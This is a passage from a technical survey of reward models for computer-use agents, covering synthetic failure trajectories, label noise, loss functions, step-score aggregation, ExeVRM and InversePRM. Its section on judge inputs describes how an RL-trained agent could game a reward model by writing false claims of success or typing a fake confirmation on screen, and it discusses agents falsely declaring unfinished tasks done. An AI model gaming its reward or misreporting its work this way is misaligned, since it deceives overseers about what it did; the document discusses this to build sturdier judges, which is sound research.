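Wang and colleagues discard an edited trajectory if it contradicts a tool's output in an unintended way, changes the user's request, or can be identified by its length or format. Three model judges then score every trajectory from 1 to 5. If their scores differ by two points or more, the case gets another review, and the developers drop it if it stays ambiguous. Finally, they keep a pair only if the trajectory that scored higher also wins a direct comparison. The judges are different models from the generators, but one judge, GPT-5.1, is closely related to GPT-5, which wrote minimal edits.

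Of all the trajectories, better and worse combined, 70 percent are natural attempts, 22 percent are minimal edits and 8 percent are rule-based edits. If nearly all the edited trajectories are among the worse ones, as their purpose suggests, they could make up as much as 60 percent of that group.

Two people also judged which trajectory was better in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests. This shows that most pairs have a clear winner, but kappa compares the two people only with each other, so it doesn't measure how often the automatic label matched their choices.

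### Constructed failures that succeed

An edited copy of a successful trajectory may still complete the task. One of the corruptions in *UI-Genie*, for example, adds needless steps after the task is done. If an agent puts the right shoe in the cart and then scrolls down the page, the shoe is still in the cart. This is a reasonable negative for teaching a model when to stop, but a trajectory reward model that should judge only the outcome would learn from it to reject a success.

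A moved click may also still be correct, since a product page may have two buttons that both add the shoe to the cart. Because several actions can be correct, Wu and colleagues had human experts label every action in their test set. For the much larger training set, they had GPT-4o write a reason for each label and discarded examples where its own judgment conflicted with the label. This removes some mislabeled negatives, but also correctly labeled ones whose errors GPT-4o missed.

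Changing the instruction also produces mislabeled negatives when the new instruction is broader than the old one. "Put a canvas shoe under 50 dollars into the cart" differs from the original request, but the 45-dollar blue shoe still fulfils it. Mislabeled negatives lower recall because they train the model to reject valid solutions that differ from the expected one.

### Traces of how the failure was made

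Even correctly labeled failures can mislead a reward model if the way they were constructed makes them recognizable. In the AgentNet part of ExeVR-53k, GPT-5.2 wrote the instructions for the failures but not for the successes. A reward model could therefore lower its penalty by recognizing GPT-5.2's style, without using the video.

Length can also reveal which trajectory is better. In six of the seven groups in Plan-RewardBench, the better and worse trajectories have average lengths within about 5 percent of each other. In the group on refusing unsafe requests, however, the worse ones average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, so a judge biased toward short answers would have an unfair advantage.

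Testing a reward model on failures made the same way as its training failures can hide such shortcuts. In the *UI-Genie* test of whole attempts, 400 of the 450 failed trajectories came from the same kinds of corruption as the training data, and only 50 were real. The results for ExeVRM are more informative because they separate synthesized failures from real ones. Its accuracy was 5.5 to 8 points above that of the best prompted judge on the three groups of test recordings with synthesized failures, but 2.6 points below on agents' own attempts, where the failures were real.

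This pattern could mean that ExeVRM partly learned to recognise synthesized pairs, but there are other possible explanations. Song and colleagues note that the model struggles with long attempts where an agent tries several things before succeeding, and human recordings probably contain fewer of these. The 2.6 points also amount to only about five trajectories. Their ablation experiments change the video resolution and compression but not the source of the negatives, so they can't show which explanation is right.

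One remedy is to use every instruction and every trajectory on both sides. The two shoe purchases from the first section make this possible.

| | Instruction asks for size 10 | Instruction asks for size 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cart holds size 10 | Success | Failure |
| Cart holds size 9 | Failure | Success |

The model has to compare the instruction with the recording because neither predicts the label by itself. The second row requires a real near miss, which hindsight relabeling turns into a success for the other instruction.

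### Failures that construction leaves out

Constructed failures also tend to be simpler than real ones. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors in 1,500 trajectories from 12 agents on OSWorld with those in three training datasets, including AgentNet. The errors in the datasets were mostly slips in carrying out an action and were visible immediately. The agents more often misjudged the state of the screen or planned badly. Annotators who reviewed 300 failed attempts found that some errors became recognisable only several steps after the agent made them.

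These datasets are used to train agents rather than reward models, but rules that repeat or move a click produce the same kind of simple, immediate error. A reward model trained on such errors may have no examples of an agent choosing the wrong spreadsheet at the start and then editing it flawlessly.

Another common failure is to declare an unfinished task done. *Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) identifies stopping too early as one of two common failure modes, along with continuing to take useless actions after a wrong turn. Experiments by Bu and colleagues suggest that agents stop too early because they don't notice their errors. They placed agents in a situation where an error had already occurred and measured how often the agent recognised it straight away. Qwen3-VL-Plus did so in 65 percent of cases and GPT-5.1 in 34 percent.

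Cutting a recording short imitates only half of this failure. The attempt ends too early, but nothing in it claims success. If the reward model reads the agent's messages, it could learn that failures end abruptly, and then accept an unfinished attempt that ends with a confident summary. A better imitation adds the false summary, much as Wu and colleagues add a "terminate" action. (ExeVRM avoids this particular trap because it sees only the instruction and the screens.)

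### Comparing constructed and real errors

Wu and colleagues compared constructed errors with actions that GPT-4o had labeled as errors. They trained the same model on 50,000 correct actions plus 50,000 examples of one kind or the other. They tested both versions on 738 actions that a language model had proposed and human experts had labeled, so the errors in the test set were real.

They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Together, these two scores determine the counts in the last two columns, assuming F1 treats correct actions as the positive class.

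| Negatives used in training | Accuracy | Correct actions accepted | Wrong actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 58.3% | 302 | 128 |
| Labeled by GPT-4o | 55.4% | 339 | 70 |
| Constructed by rules | 60.0% | 334 | 109 |

The constructed errors gave better results, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the errors labeled by GPT-4o contain substantial noise. The experiment therefore compares constructed errors with badly labeled real ones. It doesn't show that constructed errors are better than real errors with reliable labels, such as the failures that OSWorld's checkers identify. The advantage over the untrained model is also only 13 actions out of 738, which could be due to chance.

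Adding negatives does not by itself make a judge strict. Both training sets made the model more lenient, since it rejected fewer wrong actions than before training, a change visible in the counts but not in the accuracy figures. For a reward, leniency is more harmful than excessive strictness. With the full dataset and a further stage of reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives 186 wrong actions rejected, so the leniency wasn't permanent. Sun and colleagues similarly found that false positives were the main error left after supervised training, and they selected such cases for a second stage.

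No published study has compared trajectory reward models trained on constructed failures with models trained on the same number of reliably labeled real failures, testing both on real failures from new tasks. ExeVR-53k contains most of the data needed for this comparison.

### Auditing a set of negatives

A developer can catch many of these problems before training with four checks.

1. **Verdict without the label.** Mix the negatives with real successes and hide the labels. A reviewer judges each trajectory and, for every failure, names the violated condition and the step where it shows. Discard negatives for which the reviewer can't do this.
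2. **Consistency.** Check that each screen follows from the action before it. If the environment is available, run the edited actions and record the new screens.
3. **Giveaways.** Train a small classifier on the instruction alone, then on the trajectory alone, then on its length. With equal numbers of successes and failures, each should be right about half the time. A clearly better result means that the data contains a shortcut.
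4. **Coverage.** Compare the errors with a random sample of real failures, and add the types that are missing. Keep other real failures for testing.

The negatives should also vary in difficulty. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026), a system that trains reward models for graphical interfaces, labels a negative easy if the intention is plainly wrong, moderate if the action belongs to a different instruction, and hard if the action looks plausible on the screen but breaks a rule. Here are three negatives for the shopping example, all made from the successful purchase of the size 10 shoe.

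| Difficulty | Construction | What the audit finds | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Change the instruction to "put a garden hose into the cart" | The label is right, but garden hoses appear only in failures | Add a successful hose purchase, and keep few negatives of this kind |
| Medium | Change step 4 to "choose size 9" | The reviewer calls it a success, because the last page shows size 10 in the cart | Run the purchase again with size 9 and record the new screens |
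| Hard | Remove step 5 and add the message "The shoe is in your cart" | The label is right, but every four-step trajectory is a failure | Add successful trajectories of the same length |

The hard negative is difficult because every visible detail is right. The page shows a blue canvas shoe at 45 dollars with size 10 selected, and the only evidence of failure is that the agent never clicked "add to cart". The first four steps can also be turned into the matching success by changing the instruction to "find a blue canvas shoe under 60 dollars and select size 10" and adding a closing message that accurately reports the result.

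For the first check, the reviewer should draw the negatives at random. If none of 300 is mislabeled, the true rate of mislabeling is probably below 1 percent. At the pace of the annotators in *AgentHER*, one person would need less than five hours to check all 300.

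## Choosing what the reward model reads, what it outputs and how it is trained

Once the successes and failures are labeled, the developer chooses which parts of a trajectory the reward model takes as input, what form its output takes, and which loss to train it with. These choices limit which errors the model can catch. The choice of input also determines how much of the evidence comes from the agent itself.

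### What the model reads

A 50-step attempt can contain 50 screenshots, 50 actions and several pages of the agent's reasoning. The table shows what the main kinds of input contribute in the shoe task.

| Input | What it shows | What the agent can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | The cart, if the attempt ends there | Which page is open at the end |
| All screenshots | Every page, including a size that the agent selected and later changed | Which pages appear, and any text it types into them |
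| List of actions | Clicks and typed text that may have left no trace on the last page | The actions, though software records them |
| Text summary | Whatever the summarizing model kept | The summary, if it draws on the agent's own account |
| Agent's reasoning and final message | Why the agent chose a size, and what it told the user | Every word |

The last row is a concern because reinforcement learning changes the policy that writes the agent's words. An agent can write "I selected size 10" without selecting it, while changing the cart requires an action in the store. Screenshots are harder to fake, but an agent could still type a false confirmation into a text editor and leave it open. A reward model that takes only screenshots also can't grade a task whose result is an answer to the user, such as finding the price of a shoe.

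In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues measured how much each input matters to general models prompted to act as judges. The judges normally received the last five screenshots and the text of every action and thought. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen changed a judge's accuracy by only two or three points, with no trend. Removing all the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average. The drop was several times larger on websites, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed earlier. Removing the thoughts but keeping the actions lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

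Most of the useful text is therefore the record of actions. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text when labeling data, which makes sense for existing recordings. If an agent will train against the reward, excluding the agent's reasoning may be worth the loss of 1.8 points. However, removing the reasoning also reversed 11.6 percent of individual verdicts, more than the 6 to 9 percent that changed when the same judge ran again with random sampling. A trained reward model might also depend on its inputs differently from a prompted judge.

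A developer can also give the reward model information that isn't in the trajectory. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the judge a written list of success conditions, derived from the instruction before judging begins. For the shoe, these would be the color, material, size, price limit and presence in the cart. This is a plausible remedy for the overlooked conditions in ARMAP if the list is complete.

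### A number, a verdict or a grade

A language model normally outputs a probability for each possible next word. To get a reward instead, Chen and colleagues added a layer to VILA, an open vision-language model, that converts its final internal state into a single score. The score takes little computation and can reflect small differences between attempts. But it comes with no explanation, so the developer can't tell whether a low score reflects the wrong shoe size or an unfamiliar page layout.

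Alternatively, the model can keep its text output and learn to write a verdict, with or without an explanation. The reward models in *OSReward* learned from verdicts with written reasoning. An explanation makes mistakes easier to diagnose, but generating it takes extra time, and it may not reflect what determined the verdict.

Written scores can also be too coarse to choose between attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge giving whole-number scores tied on 27 percent of comparisons in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The paper instead averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose a judge assigns 60 percent to a score of 18 for each of two attempts, and the other 40 percent to 15 for the first and 19 for the second. Both attempts get a written score of 18, but their averages are 16.8 and 18.4.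 Using twenty score levels instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, without any training. Similarly, if a model answers yes or no, the probability it assigns to "yes" can serve as a continuous reward.

The output format can also affect generalization. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared an added scoring layer with an implicit reward, which is based on how much more probable a response is under the trained model than under the original one. They trained both types from six language models, using the same data and loss. The implicit rewards depended more on exact wording and usually did worse on paraphrased or translated responses, but they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The main conclusions about the scoring layer also held when the reward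 was the probability of "yes". The experiments used ordinary text responses, and an unfamiliar application changes both the wording and the subject, so it's unclear which type would transfer better between agent tasks.

One of their experiments also bears on the premise that judging is easier than doing. They trained an implicit reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once. It picked the valid route in 99.3 percent of test pairs but could not generate a single valid one.

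Some judges give grades instead of a yes or no. For software agents, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) rates the finished trajectory on several criteria and adds the weighted scores, so one failed attempt can rank above another. In *OS-Genesis*, Sun and colleagues combined completion and coherence in a single score from 1 to 5, so a 4 could describe either a clumsy success or a tidy near miss. Grades are also harder to get right. In *OSReward*, the best judge was correct on about 90 percent of success verdicts but averaged only in the low sixties when grading the quality of successful attempts. Judges were better at ordering the attempts than at assigning the correct grade.

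### Combining step scores

A step reward model produces one score per action, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), on data-analysis agents, gives the sum and the mean as the typical choices. *VersaPRM* (2025), on step-by-step reasoning, uses the mean, the minimum and the score of the last step.

Suppose the near miss in the shoe shop receives 0.9 for every step except the click on size 9, which receives 0.1. A slower but successful attempt receives 0.7 for each of its five steps.

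| Rule | Near miss | Success | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 + 0.1 = 3.7 | 3.5 | Near miss |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.70 | Near miss |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.70 | Near miss |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.70 | Success |
| Soft minimum | 0.15 | 0.70 | Success |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 | Success |

The sum also favors long attempts, since ten mediocre steps at 0.5 add up to 5.0. Wan and colleagues average the step scores in SeekJudge for this reason. The geometric mean multiplies the T scores and takes the T-th root, so one low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary mean. The soft minimum is a weighted average that gives low scores more weight:

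soft minimum = Σ wₜ sₜ, with wₜ = exp(−sₜ/k) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/k)

Here sₜ is the score of step t, wₜ is its weight, j runs over all the steps, and k controls the softness. The table uses k = 0.2. The result approaches the minimum as k approaches zero and the mean as k grows.

Using the minimum step score as the trajectory's score suits tasks where one mistake ruins the result, but it also penalizes an agent that clicks size 9, notices the mistake, and changes it to size 10. The final cart is right, but the trajectory still gets a low score because of the wrong click.

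No rule was best in every experiment. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for choosing among eight solutions to visual reasoning problems and found the geometric mean best or nearly best throughout. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) tested a similar choice on agents. In WebShop, the minimum gave a success rate of 33.0 percent, the mean 30.0 and the geometric mean 16.7. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the mean was best at 16.7 percent and the minimum worst of the three at 10.0. The combined scores were the agent's own word probabilities rather than learned rewards, and the results come from a single run, so they are only a rough guide. A developer with labeled trajectories can test the rules directly with little effort.

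### Training on pairs or on single trajectories

Chen and colleagues train on pairs of trajectories for the same instruction. Let x be the instruction, h⁺ a trajectory that fulfils it, h⁻ one that doesn't, and R(x, h) the reward model's score for trajectory h. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻))

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, this value is the probability that h⁺ is the better trajectory. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs.

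Suppose the successful shoe purchase scores 2.0 and the near miss scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the preference probability is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82 ≈ 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70.

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two trajectories' scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, and the model could add a different constant to the scores for each instruction without changing the loss. The scores therefore rank attempts at one task but don't provide a threshold for success. A score of 2.0 might belong to a success on one task and a failure on another, and the best of eight attempts may still have failed. A developer can choose a cut-off using separate labeled trajectories, but the same cut-off may not suit every task.

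This also matters for group relative policy optimization, the training method from the first section that compares several attempts at one task. Subtracting the group's average removes the arbitrary constant, but a failed attempt can still be reinforced. Suppose all four attempts fail and score 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. After normalization, they receive about +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, the same values a yes-or-no reward would produce if only the first had succeeded. A correct yes-or-no reward would give all four a zero, so none would be reinforced.

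The penalty introduced with the constructed failures, called binary cross-entropy, uses one labeled trajectory at a time. With y = 1 for a success, y = 0 for a failure, and p = σ(R(x, h)) as the predicted probability of success, it is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

With the same two scores, the successful purchase has p ≈ 0.88 and a binary loss of 0.13. The near miss has p ≈ 0.62 and a loss of 0.97, because the model assigns a higher probability to success than to failure even though the size is wrong. The pairwise loss was low despite this error because the two scores were in the right order.

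This gives the developer a natural threshold at p = 0.5, but the probabilities depend on the share of successes in the training data. If half the training examples are successes and the agent succeeds in only a tenth of its attempts, p will tend to be too high. The way the failures were made also affects the choice of loss. A failure made by changing a success's instruction has the same recording as the success but a different instruction, so the two don't form the kind of pair Chen and colleagues use. The developer can still train on that failure with binary cross-entropy, which doesn't require pairs.

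*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) compared the two approaches on a step reward model for ALFWorld. The game reports whether each attempt succeeded. For the absolute version, the label Q̂(s, a) is the average eventual reward of recorded attempts that took action a in situation s, scaled to between 0 and 1. If seven of ten such attempts succeeded, the label is roughly 0.7. The loss is binary cross-entropy with Q̂ in place of y. The relative version trains with the pairwise loss on pairs of actions from the same situation whose labels differ by at least a set margin.

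Agents trained with the two reward models, both based on 70,000 attempts, reached similar success rates. Choudhury found this surprising, since comparing two actions in one situation seems easier than scoring either one. One explanation in the paper is that the relative version had much less data, because it has to discard any situation the agent visited only once. The experiment therefore doesn't show which loss is better with equal amounts of data. It also used the scores only to rank actions, so it couldn't reveal any harm from the missing threshold.

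### ExeVRM as a worked design

Song and colleagues designed ExeVRM to work with any agent, so its only inputs are the instruction and a video made of one screenshot (a keyframe) per action. Leaving out the agent's reasoning and list of actions makes recordings of people and of 30 different agents directly comparable.

The size of the input makes it difficult to process. The model represents images as tokens, each covering a small patch of the screen, and one 1280 by 720 pixel frame produces 880 tokens. Most are redundant because a click usually changes only a small part of the page, so ExeVRM removes tokens in two ways during training.

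- Spatial pruning links neighboring patches that look alike and removes any linked region of more than 40 patches, such as a blank background.
- Temporal pruning compares each patch with the last version it kept at the same position. If the two are almost identical (a cosine similarity above 0.9999), it drops the new one. Otherwise it keeps the new patch and uses it for later comparisons.

A token stays only if both methods keep it. When an agent clicks "9" in the shoe shop, temporal pruning keeps the patches around the newly highlighted button and drops the unchanged menus, which already appear in an earlier frame.

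Song and colleagues built ExeVRM from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. They froze the image encoder and trained the rest to answer "correct" or "incorrect", which is much like training with binary cross-entropy. In a longer version of the prompt, they also asked for the time range in which a failed attempt went wrong. ExeVRM's ranges overlapped more with those marked by human annotators than any comparison model's did.

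The test set contains 789 recordings, half of them successes.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExeVRM, 8 billion parameters | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 80.3% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| ExeVRM, 4 billion parameters | 80.1% | 79.2% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 82.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained for judging | 72.9% | 73.7% | 71.3% |
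| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% | 83.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained for judging | 67.7% | 77.6% | 49.9% |

Training added 17 points to the 8-billion-parameter model, which is strong evidence that the data taught it something about these recordings. But its lead over Seed-2.0 Pro comes entirely from accepting more of the successful recordings. The figures imply that ExeVRM also accepts about 18 percent of the failures, compared with about 14 percent for Seed-2.0 Pro. False positives in a reward reinforce bad behavior, so ExeVRM is not clearly the better choice on accuracy alone, though a small open model is much easier to run at scale. The comparison also predates Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two of the most accurate judges in *OSReward*.

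The ablations, which change one part of the design at a time, support high resolution more clearly than any particular pruning method. Raising the resolution from 360 to 720 lines increased the larger model's accuracy from 81.5 to 84.7 percent and its recall from 80.5 to 87.7. On the smaller model, spatial pruning alone gave 77.6 percent, temporal pruning alone 80.3, and both together 80.1. Song and colleagues suspect that spatial pruning sometimes removes faint but decisive details. Combining the two mainly saves memory. Training with 50 frames needed about 50 gigabytes, compared with 68 for temporal pruning alone.

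The settings used to get *ExeVRM*'s headline figure of 84.7 percent are uncertain. The model card for the version released by lime-nlp gives the same figure, but lists different pruning thresholds from the paper and a limit of 50 frames instead of 100.

Song and colleagues also conclude that dense video works better than a few screenshots. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, given the last screenshot and a short list of actions, reached 68.0 percent on Mac and Windows recordings, compared with 89.0 for ExeVRM. But only ExeVRM had been trained to judge, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the input from the effect of training. The two also seem to have been tested on different mixes of successes and failures. The printed accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 76 percent of the recordings were successes for the prompted judge and 50 percent for ExeVRM.

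A fair test would train the same model on video, on a few screenshots, and on video with the list of actions. Without that test, it is unknown how much leaving out the actions hurts performance. The loss may be smaller than the 7.2 points in *OSReward*, where judges without text had only five screenshots, because ExeVRM's video often shows the typed text in an earlier frame.

### Whether ExeVRM's test tasks also occur in training

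Song and colleagues describe the test set as a held-out split of their data, but other recordings of the same tasks may have stayed in the training set. The agent portion of the test began with 200 attempts at ten OSWorld tasks. The full dataset has about 64 attempts per OSWorld task, or roughly 640 for ten tasks. If the split removed only the 200 test attempts, around 440 attempts at the same tasks stayed in training, and ExeVRM could have learned from them what each finished task looks like.

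The paper doesn't state that the ten tasks were excluded, so overlap is likely but unconfirmed. Even with this possible advantage, ExeVRM did slightly worse than the best prompted judge on these attempts.

Song and colleagues set aside 200 unique pairs of task and recording for each of the other three groups. Most of these tasks have only one recording, so setting aside a pair probably removed its task from training too. However, based on the paper, the same recording could have remained in training with a different instruction. The training and held-out sets also contain largely the same applications. The 84.7 percent is therefore best read as accuracy on new recordings from familiar software, and for the OSWorld portion perhaps only on new attempts at familiar tasks.

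## Learning the reward by contrasting expert steps with the agent's own

A fixed set of failures goes out of date as the agent improves and makes different mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by contrasting the expert's behavior with the agent's current behavior. The developer needs demonstrations and an environment in which the agent can practice, but no constructed failures and, in principle, no success labels.

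### Inverse reinforcement learning as a game

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy. Let s be the state, which for a language-model agent is the history of observations and actions so far, and let a be the next action. Choudhury writes the problem as a game between a reward r and a policy π:

min over π, max over r: E_expert[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)]

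Each E is an average over the expert's steps or the agent's. Training alternates between updating the reward to maximize the gap and updating the policy to minimize it. An early agent in the shoe shop might forget to choose a size, so training raises the reward for choosing one. If the agent then chooses the wrong size, the reward has to distinguish right sizes from wrong ones. Each new reward is trained against the attempts of all earlier policies, because otherwise it could stop penalizing a missing size and the agent could start forgetting to choose one again.

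In 2000, Ng and Russell set out the problem of inferring a reward function from expert behavior. In 2016, Ho and Ermon introduced generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell expert behavior from the agent's, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies the same idea to written reasoning, with a critic that compares a language model's answers with an expert's.

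### Deriving a step reward from the game

Solving the game directly would be slow, because every change to r would require a new estimate of how each action affects later rewards. Choudhury's method, InversePRM, learns that long-run value directly. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect after action a if the current policy then takes over, with each further step discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. If s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy takes there, then on average

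Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Q(s′, a′)

and therefore

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

A single model of Q therefore provides both the one-step reward for the game and the step score for training the agent. Each round has four steps.

1. The current agent attempts tasks. Its transitions (s, a, s′) join a growing negative set D⁻, while the expert's transitions form the positive set D⁺.
2. For every transition in both sets, the current agent proposes the next action a′. The expert's real next action would be wrong here, because Q measures how well the current agent would continue.
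3. The reward model learns to classify transitions, with expert transitions labeled 1 and agent transitions labeled 0.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to choose actions with a high Q, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

The loss in step 3 is binary cross-entropy on the difference between successive values:

L = −E_D⁺[log σ(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′))] − E_D⁻[log(1 − σ(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)))]

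The paper has a plus sign before the second term, which must be a mistake. Minimizing that version would raise the scores of the agent's transitions without limit, when the classifier is meant to score them low.

Here is one transition from each set, with invented values and γ = 0.9. In both, the current agent's next action would be "add to cart".

| | Expert chooses size 10 | Agent chooses size 9 |
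|---|---|---|
| Q(s, a) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Q(s′, a′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One-step reward | 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 | 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6 |
| Predicted probability that the step is the expert's | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Loss | 0.29 | 1.04 |

The total loss is 1.33, and most of it comes from the agent's click, so training mainly lowers the value of choosing size 9. If that value rose to 3.5, the total would increase to 2.96. With the printed plus sign, the same rise would lower the total from −0.75 to −2.38, so training would raise the value of the wrong size.

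This calculation counts the agent's click as negative only because the agent made it, so a correct click on size 10 would have received the same label.

### Results on household tasks

Choudhury tested InversePRM on ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks. The expert was an 8-billion-parameter model from earlier work, trained with feedback from GPT-4o, and it supplied 10,000 demonstrations. The learner had 3 billion parameters. The table shows success on 134 games kept out of training.

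| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 63.4% |
| InversePRM starting policy | 64.9% |
| InversePRM after one round | 82.8% |
| InversePRM after two rounds | 86.6% |
| Expert | 91.0% |

The final agent solved 31 more games than the imitator. As *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) explains, an agent that only imitates never observes the results of actions the expert didn't take. InversePRM gives the agent that experience, and Choudhury attributes its advantage to learning to recover from mistakes.

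The second round is less convincing because the agent succeeded in only five more games, which could be chance. Most of the remaining gap between the agent and the expert is in tasks that involve two objects, where the final agent succeeded in 64.7 percent of games and the expert in 94.1 percent. The games also come from the same six categories as the training tasks, so they don't test whether the reward works for a new kind of task.

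An agent trained on the game's own success signal with AgentPRM, a related method by Choudhury, reached a success rate of 73.9 percent after one round and 85.8 percent after two. Demonstrations gave a much faster start and a similar result by the second round. Choudhury explains that demonstrations contain good actions that an agent would otherwise have to discover by trial and error. The size of this advantage is unclear because the paper lists 70,000 practice attempts for AgentPRM in this comparison, but earlier reports identical success rates for a version that used 10,000 per round.

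### Choosing which policy to keep

InversePRM ends by keeping the policy that does best on a validation set. This is easy in ALFWorld because the game reports success. A developer without a task checker needs another way to choose the policy.

The learned reward is a poor substitute for the agent's success rate. Each round trains a new reward model against a different set of agent attempts, so scores from different rounds aren't on the same scale. A high score can also be misleading. In one AgentPRM run, the learned reward kept rising while the success rate fell.

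People could label the attempts instead. ALFWorld has 139 evaluation games similar to its training games, so comparing two policies on them would take 278 labels, or about four hours at the pace of the annotators in *AgentHER*. But a measured success rate of 85 percent would have a standard error of about 3 points, too imprecise to choose reliably between policies as close as those from the two rounds. The developer could also fix the number of rounds in advance, at the risk of keeping a policy that had already started to get worse.

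*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) also trains a reward without an external verifier, in this case for written reasoning. Its published results still rely on a verifier, because the checkpoint kept is the one with the most correct answers on validation questions.

### Comparing two actions in the same situation

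In InversePRM, expert and agent transitions often start from different states, so the classifier can tell many of them apart by the page alone. This gives the agent little guidance about what to do on an ordinary product page.

*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* removes this shortcut by comparing actions at the same point in the history. At each step of a trusted demonstration, the agent proposes an alternative action, and the reward model learns to prefer the demonstrated one. The agent then trains on the reward model's scores, and the two continue to improve in turn. If some tasks have a checker, transitions that pass it can be added to the demonstrations. The trajectory reward is the minimum or soft minimum of the step scores.

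*Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) uses a related comparison to train a verifier for phone agents. The verifier learns to score the right action above the other actions available at each step. One demonstrated step can be paired with every alternative on the screen, which gave 50 times as many training examples.

Double-Helix is motivated by the concern that general language models used as judges favor fluent, model-like behavior and accept too many failures. Its abstract reports state-of-the-art precision on AgentRewardBench, which tests automatic judges of agents, but gives no figure. It also describes the 7-billion-parameter generator as competitive on ScreenSpot-V2, ScreenSpot-Pro and Mind2Web. The two ScreenSpot tests measure whether a model can find the right element on a screen, which is only part of completing a task.

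Comparing actions from the same state makes the comparison cleaner, but the label still depends on who proposed the action. Suppose the demonstrator typed a search and the agent proposes opening the "canvas shoes" category. Both routes lead to the shoe, but the verifier is trained to score the category click lower. If it gives that click 0.2 and every other step 0.9, the minimum rule assigns 0.2 to a successful attempt. The method could avoid this by carrying out the alternative action, but it would again need a checker or a judge to assess the outcome.

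### Expert-like behavior and successful behavior

The main objection to these methods is that the classifier learns what is typical of the expert, and success is only part of that. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), for example, explicitly defines its reward as an expert-likeness score, the logarithm of the probability that a response came from the expert.

For any kind of trajectory, the best possible classifier outputs the fraction of examples of that kind that came from experts. To see the problem, suppose the training data contains 100 shoe purchases by experts and 100 attempts by the agent.

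| Kind of trajectory | Expert | Agent | Probability of "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right shoe, found by searching | 90 | 40 | 90/130 = 0.69 |
| Right shoe, found by browsing categories | 10 | 50 | 10/60 = 0.17 |
| Wrong size | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The reward still ranks both successes above the failure, but training pushes the agent more strongly toward searching than toward fixing the remaining size errors. If the agent matched the expert exactly, every kind of trajectory would get 0.5 and the reward would carry no information. A real classifier trained on limited data would then tend to learn accidental details of the demonstrations.

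Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much training suffers when the agent's successes are used as negatives. They used BabyAI, a simple grid world where an agent follows written instructions, and a discriminator that scored whole trajectories. In one condition, they used the environment's true reward to remove the agent's successes from the negatives, without showing that reward to the agent. The table gives success rates with the smallest sets of demonstrations, roughly 2,000 to 5,500 per task.

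| Negatives used to train the reward | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation) | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| All of the agent's attempts | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Only the agent's failures | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Agent attempts with swapped instructions, plus unfinished demonstrations | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

When the agent's successes were labeled as failures, the adversarial method did no better than imitation on any of the three tasks. With 64 times as many demonstrations, removing the agent's successes still helped, but only by 1 to 2.5 points. This is strong evidence that the mislabeling itself hurts performance, at least when demonstrations are scarce.

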